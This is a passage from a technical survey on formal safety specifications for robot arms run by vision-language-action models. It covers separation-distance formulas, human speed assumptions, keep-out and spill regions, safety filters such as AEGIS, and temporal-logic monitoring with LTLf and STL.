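A monitor that applies this formula literally can record a violation even when the safety system works as designed. Without the last three terms, S is 0.89 metres when the arm moves at 1.0 metre per second. If a person comes closer than that, the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, during which the gap shrinks by 0.26 metres and S stays the same. The arm still stops in time, but the monitor has already recorded a moving arm closer than S. To satisfy the formula, the controller would have to detect the approach one reaction time earlier, at 1.15 metres. That is early enough because S shrinks faster than the gap once braking begins.

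A more lenient formula expresses the purpose directly: always (the arm is stopped or d ≥ C_total). It lets the arm use up the stopping distance, as intended, and prohibits only movement within the final allowance. A controller needs S(t) to determine when to brake, but a test of whether the braking worked needs the lenient formula.

### Tests at NIST

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied a test of the lenient kind while ISO was still drafting the formula. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012), they used two laser scanners to track people around a seven-axis robot. The system paused the robot whenever the gap fell below the calculated minimum. For safety, they tested it with a mannequin instead of a person, pushing it towards the robot on a rolling platform while an independent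 camera system recorded both positions. The robot failed if it was still moving when its distance from the mannequin fell below 1.15 metres, a threshold that allowed for the dimensions of both and for position errors.

For a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and a person approaching at 2.0, they calculated a minimum distance of 2.15 metres. The person's travel made up 1.02 metres of this because the system was slow, with a reaction time of 0.41 seconds. The calculation includes another 0.9 metres for the person but seems to omit, by mistake, the 0.25 metres that the formula requires for the robot. Adding it would raise the minimum to 2.40 metres.

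With this fixed minimum, the robot stopped in time on every approach. In further trials, the system continuously recalculated the minimum from the measured speeds of the robot and the mannequin. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, but at 2.0 metres per second it was still moving when it reached the 1.15-metre threshold. Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's position could explain this. Another possible cause is that the braking terms in their printed formula stay fixed at their values for 0.5 metres per second. The robot needs 2.5 centimetres to brake at that speed, but 40 centimetres at 2.0 metres per second. If the software used the same fixed values, the robot started braking too late.

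Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* later gave guidance on applying the ISO method. It describes SSM as performed by external observer systems in the robot's workcell. This is useful for a VLA because an external system can measure distances and stop the arm without any information about the network.

### Braking from a motion the policy has not chosen

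An external system must still calculate how far the arm will travel before it stops. The formula assumes the arm keeps its current speed during the reaction time. An engineer can check this assumption for a programmed path, but a VLA may start a new chunk of actions that speeds the arm up during that time.

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second needs a gap of 0.49 metres before the last three terms are added. If the policy accelerates the arm to 1.0 metre per second during the 0.1-second reaction time, the person and the arm together cover about 0.87 metres before the arm stops. The specification must use the highest speed the arm could reach before braking begins, or a separate controller must limit the acceleration. Either choice makes the arm slower than the formula implies.

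Braking is easier to predict when the robot's own controller performs the stop, as it does on most industrial arms. Even then, a humanoid robot's braking can be hard to predict. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The paper therefore reports a worst-case bound based on measured stopping times rather than a certified distance.

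A fixed arm's stopping distance also varies with load, temperature and wear. In the example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the robot needs a gap of 1.90 metres under the original assumptions, so a measured gap of 2.0 metres is enough. Under the conditions on a particular day, the same gap is 0.86 metres too short. A monitor that uses the brake performance measured at installation would still report that the robot was obeying the rule.

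### How fast people move

The usual figures for a person's speed, 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second, come from ISO 13855, a general standard for positioning safety devices around machines. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 2.0 metres per second for the upper limbs and 1.6 for walking. If the distance calculated at the higher speed is more than half a metre, a designer may recalculate it at 1.6 but must keep at least half a metre. Presumably the lower speed is allowed because an arm can reach only so far before the whole body has to move.

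For the soup arm, a hand speed of 2.0 metres per second gives 1.05 metres before the last three terms, so this rule would let the designer use 1.6 metres per second instead and return to 0.89 metres. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also contains calculations for separation distances that change during operation, with separate clauses for when the direction a person approaches from is known and when it is unknown.

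Some researchers assume that people move much more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.8 metres per second, citing the size of the workspace. With the paper's other values and constant deceleration, S is about 0.35 metres, and at 1.6 metres per second it would be 0.53 metres. A small table limits how far a person can walk, but they can still reach out quickly, for example to grab a sliding laptop.

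### What the sensors can see

The value of d depends on which body parts the sensors observe. The NIST scanners swept horizontally about 0.4 metres above the floor and detected legs, so the 0.9-metre allowance had to cover the rest of the person, including outstretched arms. Such a system works for someone walking up to a robot, but it cannot detect whether a person already seated at the table has put a hand beside the jar.

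Cameras that estimate a skeleton can locate individual joints, which permits a smaller allowance. However, the common 18-point skeleton ends at the wrists, so when someone reaches towards the robot arm, their fingertips can be almost 20 centimetres closer than the nearest tracked point, and C has to cover the difference.

Sensors cannot measure the distance to a person hidden behind an object. Szabo and colleagues wrote software to detect areas hidden from their scanners, but had not yet connected it to the controller that stopped the robot. Their system also ignored places where it had recorded a stationary object. If someone moved the object, a person could enter through that space undetected. On the soup table, the moving arm and jar can each block a camera's view of a hand. A cautious specification would define d as the distance to the nearest place where an unseen person could be, although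 this could stop the arm whenever it blocked its own camera.

### Shorter distances from data

Many engineers consider the standard distances a serious drawback. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German system integrators in which 75% of respondents thought safety standards limited what collaborative robots could achieve.

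Bajrami and colleagues looked for a way to reduce lost time without changing the assumed human speed. A larger protective zone allows the robot to move faster, but people walking past trigger more stops. They recorded where people walked around two production cells over several shifts, replayed those paths against each possible zone, and chose the zone that would lose the least time. In one cell, the protective distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The software only recommends a zone, which a safety engineer then reviews, so a camera error can make the recommendation worse but cannot weaken the installed protection.

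A larger gain requires predicting how a person will move. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use the person's measured speed and acceleration to calculate how close the person and robot would come if the robot braked now. Their controller then slows the robot or steers it slightly off its path. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, it completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place task, against 41 for a standard SSM controller. Some of this gain comes from steering rather than prediction, because the standard controller could not leave its path and had to wait whenever a person stood in the way.

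The calculation assumes constant acceleration while the robot brakes. In a test with a physical UR10e arm, the person sometimes approached so fast that the gap fell below the minimum while the robot was still moving towards them. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but this guarantee depends on people moving as the model predicts. They recommend increasing C to cover the errors, which would cancel part of the gain.

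In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) measured how often predictions fail. Their neural network takes two seconds of a person's movement as input and predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, which is also the soup arm's total stopping time. They draw a sphere around each predicted position and set its size with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out data to choose a region that should contain the true position with a specified probability, here 99.99%.

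The median volume of these spheres was 0.090 cubic metres, against 0.686 for spheres that allow movement in any direction at 2.0 metres per second. This is a 7.6-fold reduction in volume, but the radius, which determines how close the robot may come, falls only by about half, from 0.55 to 0.28 metres. The smaller spheres also missed more often. In 1.3% of predictions, at least one joint left its sphere at some point, compared with 0.29% for the worst-case spheres. (The worst-case spheres can miss because the camera's estimate of the starting position may be wrong.)

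A failed prediction is dangerous only if the robot then hits the person. Thumm and colleagues placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four dangerous contacts with their method and none with the worst-case model. From this they calculated an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just below the 10⁻⁶ limit for the reliability level that collaborative robots commonly need. They assumed that a person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. Someone who shares a table with the arm would be there far longer. If the risk rose in proportion, 30 minutes per hour would raise the bound to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the limit.

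### Worst-case or predicted motion

A rule that assumes worst-case motion requires no knowledge of the person. It covers a tired worker, a visitor and someone who suddenly changes direction, provided they stay below the assumed speed. It is also easy to check, because an assessor can measure the stopping time and repeat the calculation.

Opponents of the worst-case model can point to the 41 laps. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that collaboration becomes impossible. The worst-case model also does not cover every possible human movement. Thumm and colleagues excluded all test movements faster than 2.0 metres per second, because the standard assumes that such movements do not occur. Both methods therefore depend on an assumption about human behaviour. Both also met the 10⁻⁶ limit in the simulations, although the worst-case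 model's bound was about six times lower, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

But the bound for predicted motion applies only to people who move like those in the data. Thumm and colleagues calibrated their predictions on half the recordings of one person in a public motion dataset and tested them on recordings of another. Accidents often begin with unusual movements, such as a stumble or a grab for a falling jar, which are likely to be rare in such data. Their system checks for unfamiliar inputs, but it responds by reusing an earlier prediction, which the 99.99% guarantee no longer covers. Falling back on the worst-case model would be safer, but the robot would stop more often.

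For now, there is a stronger case for basing the decision to stop on the person's worst-case motion and using predicted motion for everything before it. A prediction that the person will reach for the laptop can make the arm slow down early or choose another route, and a wrong prediction then only delays the arm. This division is also why Bajrami and colleagues could install their cameras in working factories. Using prediction this way does not shorten the required gap, though, so an arm at a small shared table will still often have to stop.

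### When contact is the purpose

Some tasks are impossible under any distance rule. A robot handing over a jar has to bring it to the person's hand, and a feeding robot has to bring a spoon to the person's mouth. For these tasks, the specification must at some point switch from SSM to power and force limiting (PFL).

One way to combine them needs only speed and distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* expresses both modes as limits on the robot's speed, which makes it possible to write:

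always (v ≤ v_SSM(d) or v ≤ v_PFL)

For a hand that the arm could clamp against the table, the calculated v_PFL was 0.22 metres per second. With the values in the table above, SSM allows that speed at a gap of 0.62 metres and higher speeds farther away. At smaller gaps, the arm may continue at 0.22 metres per second instead of stopping, provided its force settings also prevent sustained squeezing. Combining SSM with PFL saves little distance during a fast approach, because slowing from 1.0 to 0.22 metres per second requires 0.78 metres and stopping requires 0.89 metres, excluding the last three terms.

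However, this formula permits slow contact at any time, with any part of the body to which the speed limit applies. That may be acceptable for an empty gripper with rounded edges. It is not acceptable for a hot jar, which the arm should bring into contact with a hand only when the person wants to take it, or for a spoon, which may touch the lips but not an eye. For these tasks, the specification needs another predicate:

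always (if no handover is under way, the arm is stopped or d ≥ S(t)) and always (if a handover is under way, the PFL limits hold)

Whether "a handover is under way" depends on what the person intends. A hand reaching for the jar can follow the same path as a hand reaching past it for the laptop, so distance and speed alone cannot distinguish them. Pagliarani and colleagues cite work in which learned features of touch signals help separate intended contact from collisions, but touch signals arrive only after contact, and the rule has to switch before it.

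A programmed robot can mark the handover as a step in its program, but a VLA has no such step, and its instruction may be only "give me the soup". An engineer could require the person to signal intent by pressing a button or saying a set phrase, which a program can check. This makes the handover slower and less natural, and the arm will stop if someone reaches for the jar without giving the signal. If the system instead infers intent from posture or gaze, a wrong inference removes the distance rule while a hand is close to the arm.

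## Forbidden regions and rules about particular objects

A rule that keeps the arm away from a laptop looks easier to write than a rule for handovers, because it doesn't require inferring a person's intentions. The simplest related rule keeps the arm out of a fixed box in space.

### A fixed box

The signed distance between two bodies is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. Let L_i(q) be the space that link i of the arm occupies at joint angles q, let B be the box, and let sd be the signed distance. The rule is:

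always (for every link i, sd(L_i(q), B) > 0)

The robustness of a rule that keeps the arm out of a box is the smallest signed distance from any link to the box at any moment. The arm's sensors measure the joint positions q, the manufacturer supplies the shapes of the links, and an engineer measures the box once. A program can therefore check this rule without a camera.

The surface of a robot arm has infinitely many points, and a program can test only some of them. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) cover the arm's surface with sample points at a fixed spacing and enlarge every obstacle by that spacing. If all the sample points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays outside the real ones. At a spacing of 2 centimetres, the arm loses 2 centimetres of usable space around every obstacle.

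### The laptop moves

People move laptops, so B becomes B(t). The joint sensors contain no information about the laptop's position, which has to come from a camera.

A safety filter that relies on outdated obstacle positions prevents few collisions. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built the SafeLIBERO test set by placing everyday objects close to the target or across the arm's path in 16 simulated tasks, for a total of 32 scenarios and 1,600 runs. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds during the run. It gave one safety filter the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With this filter, the arm collided in 71% of runs on average, compared with 76% with no filter. A filter that updated the positions at every step reduced collisions to 27%.

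Even that filter updates only the centre of each object and keeps the shape it measured at the start. If someone opens the laptop, the region keeps the shape of a closed one. When the arm blocks the camera's view, the tracker leaves the object at its last known position, even if someone is pushing it aside.

### The jar becomes part of the arm

Let J(t) be the space the jar occupies. While the arm holds the jar, the jar needs a clause of its own:

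always (for every link i, sd(L_i(q), B(t)) > 0) and always (if the arm holds the jar, sd(J(t), B(t)) > 0)

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition more compactly: the volume of the robot and any object it manipulates must never intersect an obstacle. The paper imposes this condition on a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training VLAs.

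On SafeLIBERO, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs without a filter. Wilkinson and colleagues raised this to 76.7% with a filter that covered only the arm, and to 91.2% with one that also covered the held object.

The robot's own sensors give the gripper's position and opening width, but not how far the jar extends below the fingers. Wilkinson and colleagues estimate this from cameras. Their program draws a box around the object, enlarges it by the farthest distance the object might shift in the grip, and then removes the parts the cameras show to be empty. If a wet jar slips farther than the distance allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds. Wilkinson and colleagues name slipping as one cause of the remaining collisions.

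A rule about avoiding an object must also specify what the distance to that object is measured from. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses instructions of the form "avoid the [object]". In two tasks, it measures distance from the whole arm and anything the arm holds. In a third, block stacking, it measures from the gripper alone, because the rule concerns which block the gripper may approach.

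### Spills that touch nothing

An open jar carried half a metre above a laptop can spill and ruin it, even though the signed distance between them is well above zero. The forbidden region therefore has to include the space above the laptop.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such regions for a physical Franka arm. They measured points on the laptop's surface, copied them to a height beyond the arm's reach, and fitted a smooth closed surface around both sets. The result is a column, C(t), that applies to the jar but not to an empty gripper:

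always (for every link i, sd(L_i(q), B(t)) > 0) and always (if the arm holds the jar, sd(J(t), C(t)) > 0)

In the tests, people steered the arm by remote control in a scene with a laptop and books. When the arm held a cup of water and had no filter, it violated at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps. A filter that enforced only geometric limits, such as avoiding collisions, reduced this to 41.9%, and a filter that also included the columns reduced it to zero. With an empty gripper, the geometric filter was enough. Each figure comes from only five runs in a scene where nothing moved except the arm and its load.

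Their formula tests the position of the gripper, so a wide jar could overhang the edge of the column. Spilled soup also doesn't fall straight down. If the jar moves horizontally at speed v and height h above the laptop, a drop that leaves it travels a further v√(2h/g) before landing, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. From a height of 30 centimetres, that is 12 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and 25 centimetres at 1.0. The last clause should therefore be:

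always (if the arm holds the jar, sd(J(t), C(t)) > v√(2h/g))

This still ignores splashes and soup that runs across the table after landing.

Brunke and colleagues also add a penalty to the filter for tilting a cup of water. They chose a penalty because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permissible motion. The arm can therefore still tilt the cup when the other constraints force it to.

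It is also unknown whether the jar contains anything that can spill. An arm can estimate the jar's weight from joint torques, but soup and dry beans can weigh the same. Peng and colleagues include 26 tasks in which the arm must carry a filled container among tableware without spilling. Their monitor can read the simulated fluid particles, but a physical arm has no equivalent sensor.

### Surfaces the arm must touch

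If every object on the table counted as an obstacle, the arm could never pick up the jar. Even the jar's own contact with the table would violate the rule at the moment of grasping, when the jar becomes part of the arm. The formula needs a clause about contacts:

always (every contact that involves the arm or the held object is on the allowed list)

Huang and colleagues use a list of this kind in their benchmark. Adapted to the soup arm, it would permit contact between:

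- the gripper and the jar, including its lid
- the jar and the surface it stood on when the arm grasped it
- the jar and its destination
- the jar and its contents.

Any other contact, apart from brief touches, is a violation, even with a background object unrelated to the task. The entry for the surface under the jar solves the problem at the moment of grasping, but it also permits the arm to drag the open jar across the table, as the lid rule does.

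Checking this clause requires knowing what the arm is touching, which a force signal does not show. The simulator records both bodies in every contact, but a physical robot would have to identify them from camera images.

Some rules apply to only part of an object. Zhang and colleagues give the example "avoid pressing the painted surface". A list of whole objects is too coarse to express this rule. Huang and colleagues' list also sets no force limits, so the jar still needs its own force envelope.

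### Fragile, hot, contaminated and edible

A closed laptop and a serving tray of the same size both appear as flat slabs to a depth camera. A program can mark the column above the laptop as forbidden only after it has recognised the slab as a laptop and linked laptops to water damage.

Words such as "fragile" need a geometric definition. When the arm puts down a fragile object, Huang and colleagues allow at most two other objects within one centimetre of it at the same height. They also restrict the surfaces on which food may come to rest, which excludes the floor.

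Contamination depends on what happened earlier. The program marks the spot where raw food touched a surface, and the mark moves with that surface. If raw meat touches a cutting board and the board then touches a plate, the plate becomes contaminated. A gripper that touches any of the three must not touch clean objects afterwards. Two plates can look identical when only one is safe to eat from, so a single camera image cannot show whether a plate is contaminated. An ordinary camera also cannot distinguish a jar of hot soup from a cold one.

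### Rules about properties

Rules about named objects multiply quickly. With ten kinds of container that can spill and fifteen kinds of electronic device, the keep-out rule becomes 150 rules, one for each pair. A single rule about properties replaces them all: the robot must never carry anything that can spill above anything that liquid can damage. This rule needs 25 entries, one for each kind of object, and a new kind of device adds only one more.

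Huang and colleagues built MANIPVERSE, an ontology (a structured catalogue of things and their properties), for this purpose. It covers 262 entities, made up of 220 categories of object and 42 classes of fixture, such as microwaves. It assigns them 60 properties through 1,569 associations, about six per entity. Four hierarchies describe what a thing is (meat is a food), what hazard it poses, what one can do with it ("microwavable"), and what role it plays in a task. Each property describes a single entity, and rules combine properties. For example, a rule that no heating appliance may run with uncookable contents applies to every such pair without listing them.

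Some entries come directly from the simulator's data, and others follow from fixed rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw." A language model helped propose the rest, which Huang and colleagues verified against real settings.

The properties belong to categories, so a full jar and an empty jar have the same entry unless another predicate tracks the contents. A missing property also produces no warning. When Huang and colleagues applied their 20 specifications to LIBERO, a set of simpler tabletop tasks, six specifications correctly never triggered, because LIBERO contains no raw food, no tap and nothing else that could trigger them. But a specification about raw food would also fail to trigger if raw chicken were on the table and its entry lacked the property "raw".

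The human audit could hardly detect such gaps. A reviewer checked 100 of the monitor's verdicts on human demonstrations and agreed with all of them. In 81 of these the monitor had found a violation, so the agreement is good evidence against false alarms. Only the other 19, where it had found none, could have revealed a missed hazard.

### Turning a recognised hazard into a constraint

A robot can ask a language model about the objects in front of it instead of consulting a catalogue. Brunke and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether particular spatial relationships between the held object and each object in the scene were unsafe. On a test set of just over 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. When they requested all the constraints at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%.

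Unnecessary constraints rule out some of the arm's routes, while a missed one can ruin a laptop, so it is better to err toward too many constraints. However, Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, and the model may miss more constraints with new objects. The zero violations in their arm tests show that the filter enforced the constraints it was given, but not that those constraints were correct.

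*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a similar conversion. A vision-language model specifies safe and unsafe areas with four relations: on, near, around and between. The software outlines the named objects in the camera image, widens the outline for "around" or fills the space the objects enclose for "between", and uses depth measurements to place the area in three dimensions. The signed distance to the area's boundary then becomes the constraint. None of the four relations describes the column above a laptop, so the keep-out rule would need a fifth relation.

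Hu and colleagues designed a constraint layer called AEGIS that plugs into an existing VLA without retraining it. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image, and names the single most critical obstacle.
2. A detector locates that object, and depth cameras measure points on its surface.
3. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as probable errors, and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the main cluster.
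4. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the layer changes the VLA's motion as little as necessary to keep the two apart.

On SafeLIBERO, AEGIS raised π0.5's rate of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, the rate rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. With rotation, task success also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm knocked over fewer objects, but it fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the longest tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, and that it may fail to recover from them.

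The paper attributes the remaining collisions to wrongly identified or located obstacles, discarded points that belonged to the object, and parts of the arm that the layer does not cover. The corners of a laptop are the points farthest from its centre.

Wilkinson and colleagues repeated the test but gave AEGIS the correct obstacle from the simulator. AEGIS still collided in 27.0% of runs. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the researchers also changed how they detected collisions. Even so, better recognition alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

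A robot needs recognition and avoidance together to follow the keep-out rule. Cui and colleagues test them separately, with one group of models avoiding obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and two other models identifying unsafe instructions. Neither test covers the case where an arm follows a safe instruction, such as "Carry the jar across the table," and touches nothing along the way, but soup drips from the jar onto the laptop.

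### An object nobody listed

Suppose the person takes out a hearing aid and leaves it on the table. AEGIS protects it only if the vision-language model selects it as the most critical obstacle. Brunke and colleagues' program assigns each object the closest match from a fixed list of categories, so it mislabels any object that isn't on the list. If the match is "cup", the hearing aid probably gets no column. The arm will still not hit it, because collision avoidance uses the measured points and needs no label.

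A specification can instead list the contacts it permits and forbid all others. Wilkinson and colleagues treat everything their sensors detect as an obstacle, except the arm itself, whatever it is holding, and boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it. This rule protects the hearing aid without naming it, provided the sensors detect something that small.

Park and colleagues treat every tracked object as an obstacle except the one the VLA is currently approaching. They identify this target from an attention head, a network component that weights different parts of the image. If no object clearly gets the most attention, they treat all of them as obstacles. But if the VLA's attention settles on the laptop, the laptop no longer counts as an obstacle, perhaps just when the arm is heading for it by mistake.

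Limiting which objects a robot may touch can prevent it from completing its task. In tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, their filter had a lower collision rate than AEGIS, 8.8% against 27.0%, but it also completed fewer tasks, 55.5% against 68.1%. The difference in completion was largest in tasks that varied the object to pick up, at 39.0% against 68.2%. Some of these failures occurred because the VLA tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. The two filters had similar shares of runs that were both successful and free of collisions, at 52.1% and 54.4%.

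For a robot near breakable things, listing permitted contacts is still a better default than listing hazards. The arm fails at its task if a permitted contact is missing from the list, which exposes the omission, whereas a missing hazard may go unnoticed until something breaks.

A list of contacts cannot prevent spills, because a spill requires no contact between the jar and the laptop. But the keep-out rule can take the same form:

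always (if the arm holds a jar that could spill, everything on which the soup could land is on the list of permitted surfaces)

The list of permitted surfaces includes the bare table but not the laptop or the hearing aid. It also leaves out the person's hand, which the original keep-out rule did not protect from hot soup. The vision system now has to recognise only the bare table, but if it mistakes a laptop for the table, the laptop loses its protection. On a crowded table there may be no permitted route, and the arm would have to wait until someone cleared one.

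## What specification languages can and cannot express

A list of permitted surfaces protects the laptop only if someone can write the rule in a language that a program can evaluate. The formulas so far come from two temporal logics, LTLf and STL. Engineers also write safety rules as constraint sets, as cost budgets for training, and in plain English. A rule that takes one line in one of these languages may be impossible to write in another. Some rules are easy to write in all of them but depend on a quantity that no sensor measures, so a more powerful language doesn't help.

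### The lid rule in LTLf

Roboticists first applied temporal logic to manipulation to plan tasks rather than to check them. He, Lahijanian and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt when they published *Towards Manipulation Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2015). Their example was a robot at a sushi bar that must serve each customer water before sushi. Every predicate had the form "object i is in location j", and a planner searched for grasps and placements that satisfied the specification. By their state-count formula, the search space grows from 272,160 states with five objects and eight locations to about 930 billion with ten objects and fifteen locations.

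Their language also lacked the operator "always", because it covered only tasks a robot can finish. An engineer would have had to write the keep-out rule as "the jar is not over the laptop until it is at its destination". The predicates did not cover lids, forces or people.

LTLf has "always". Formally, a trace is a sequence τ₀, …, τ_H, where τ_t is the set of predicates that are true at step t. "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings, and two temporal operators are basic:

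- "Next φ" holds at step t if the trace has a step t + 1 and φ holds there.
- "φ until ψ" holds at step t if ψ holds at some step j, with t ≤ j ≤ H, and φ holds at every step from t to j − 1.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and "φ weak until ψ" means "(φ until ψ) or always φ". The complete formula that Peng and colleagues use for their jar tasks is:

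(on table weak until closed) and always (not dropped and upright)

Their software compiles each clause into its own automaton, so the monitor can report which clause failed. The lid clause uses "weak until", so it holds at a step if the jar is closed, or if the jar is on the table and the clause holds from the next step on. Its automaton therefore needs three states: satisfied (the clause is true for good), violated (it is false for good) and waiting (it must still be checked on the rest of the trace).

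Suppose the lid touches the rim at step 2, reads as closed for one step and bounces open. The last column shows the stricter formula, which requires the jar to be on the table whenever it is open.

| Step | On table | Closed | Lid clause | Always (on table or closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | waiting | no violation |
| 1 | yes | no | waiting | no violation |
| 2 | yes | yes | satisfied | no violation |
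| 3 | yes | no | satisfied | no violation |
| 4 | no | no | satisfied | violated |

At step 4 the arm lifts an open jar, but the lid clause still counts as satisfied because a single "closed" reading satisfied it for the rest of the run. Huang and colleagues reduce this kind of error for several of their predicates by accepting a change only after it has lasted five steps (a quarter of a second).

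The automata for ordinary "until" and "weak until" have the same states and transitions, but the one for ordinary "until" rejects a trace that ends in the waiting state. Peng and colleagues preferred "weak until" because an idle robot's trace ends there. Because an idle robot then counts as perfectly safe, they separately record whether the arm ever touched a task object. For VLAs without fine-tuning, the arm never touched one in half to four-fifths of the apparently safe runs.

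"Weak until" suits the lid rule because an open jar on a table harms nobody, but it is too weak for a rule such as "hold the hot jar level until it stands on the table", since an arm that held the jar level in the air indefinitely would comply.

Automata can express every rule that LTLf can, and some that it cannot. Manganaris and colleagues note the same relationship between automata and linear temporal logic on infinite sequences. Suppose the jar's lid has a push-button latch that locks on one press and unlocks on the next, so the jar is locked after an odd number of presses. An automaton with two states can track this, but no LTLf formula over the predicate "pressed" can. An engineer can add the predicate "locked" and have other software count the presses.

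### Templates that say "eventually"

Huang and colleagues wrote ten LTLf templates for kitchen robots. Five of them show how often an "eventually" enters a safety rule:

| Template | Formula | "Eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Stable grasp | Always (if an object is grasped, the grasp is stable until release) | implied by "until" |
| Stable release | Always (if an object is released, it eventually settles) | stated |
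| Mechanism safety | Always (if a moving door or drawer hits something, the arm eventually retracts and the mechanism eventually recovers) | stated twice |
| Reaching in | Always (if the gripper reaches inside, the door is fully open) | none |
| Placing inside | Always (if the arm starts placing an object inside, it does not release the object until the object is inside) | implied by "until" |

A template for containment, under which poured liquid must end up in the intended vessel, also states "eventually".

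A violation of an "eventually" requirement is certain only at the last step of a trace, which leaves no steps to observe whether the robot recovered. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced every "eventually" with a deadline of 100 steps, or five seconds. "Eventually settled" became "no timeout until settled", where "timeout" is an added predicate that becomes true after 100 steps.

The deadline changes what the rule requires. For mechanism safety, the implemented version requires only that the arm begin to retract within five seconds, so a drawer that presses on an object for 4.9 seconds passes. The formula also still contains an ordinary "until", so if a recording stops two seconds after a pour, while the liquid is still moving, the formula is false under LTLf even though the deadline has not passed.

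The grasp template had to change more. Read literally, it counts a run as a violation if the recording ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly. It can also miss a real fault, because an object that slips out of the gripper and lands may look like a release. Huang and colleagues replaced it with two rules:

- While the arm holds an object, the object stays fixed in the grip until the grasp ends or the recording does.
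- When a grasp ends, either the robot released the object on purpose, or the object does not leave the gripper before the robot grasps it again.

The monitor counts either an opening gripper or existing support for the object as evidence of purpose. Changes like this turned the ten templates into 20 specifications over 52 predicates. The readable formula may differ considerably from the one a program can run, so a reviewer's approval of the readable formula does not cover the monitor.

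An automaton in its violated state stays there, so it cannot show whether the fault lasted a tenth of a second or a minute, or whether it happened again. Huang and colleagues pair each specification with a recovery formula. For the grasp, the version in their main text is:

always (if the object is grasped but not safely and not released, then eventually it is safely grasped and released)

After a violation, the monitor waits for the recovery condition, then resets the automaton to its starting state and continues. If an object slips at three seconds, is secure again at four and slips again at six, the monitor counts two violations and measures how long each lasted. The printed recovery condition requires the object to be grasped and released at the same moment, which is hardly possible. The version that was run uses "or", so the condition is met when the object is fixed in the grip again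 or the grasp has ended.

For the lid rule, the recovery condition could be "the jar is on the table or closed". Meeting it would let the monitor start watching for the next violation. Any soup spilled before then is still on the table, so the safety record should keep the violation even after a recovery.

### STL and robustness

An STL predicate has the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the measured signals, such as 280 − F for a contact force F. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines STL with the operators "not", "and" and an "until" that carries a time interval. "φ until ψ within [a, b]" requires ψ to hold at some time between a and b seconds from now, and φ to hold until then.

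Some versions of STL also have operators for the past. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) includes "once", which means that something is true now or was true earlier. The lid rule then becomes:

always (if the jar is off the table, then once (the jar was closed))

This is equivalent to the "weak until" version and closer to the English sentence. A monitor can evaluate it at each moment without waiting for future events.

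To calculate robustness, a program replaces each logical operator with arithmetic:

- A predicate μ(x) ≥ 0 has the value μ(x).
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "always" takes the minimum over time.
- "Or" takes the maximum of its parts, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

To evaluate "φ until ψ", the program checks each time at which ψ could end the wait. For each of these times, it takes the smaller of ψ's value at that time and φ's lowest value before it. It then picks the time with the highest result.

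The contact rule can be written as "always (F ≤ 280) and always (eventually within 0.5 seconds, F ≤ 140)", where F is the force in newtons. The samples below are 0.25 seconds apart, and the force stays at 90 newtons after the last one.

| Time | F | 280 − F | 140 − F | Highest 140 − F within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 0 N | 280 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.25 s | 210 N | 70 | −70 | 20 |
| 0.50 s | 150 N | 130 | −10 | 50 |
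| 0.75 s | 120 N | 160 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.00 s | 90 N | 190 | 50 | 50 |

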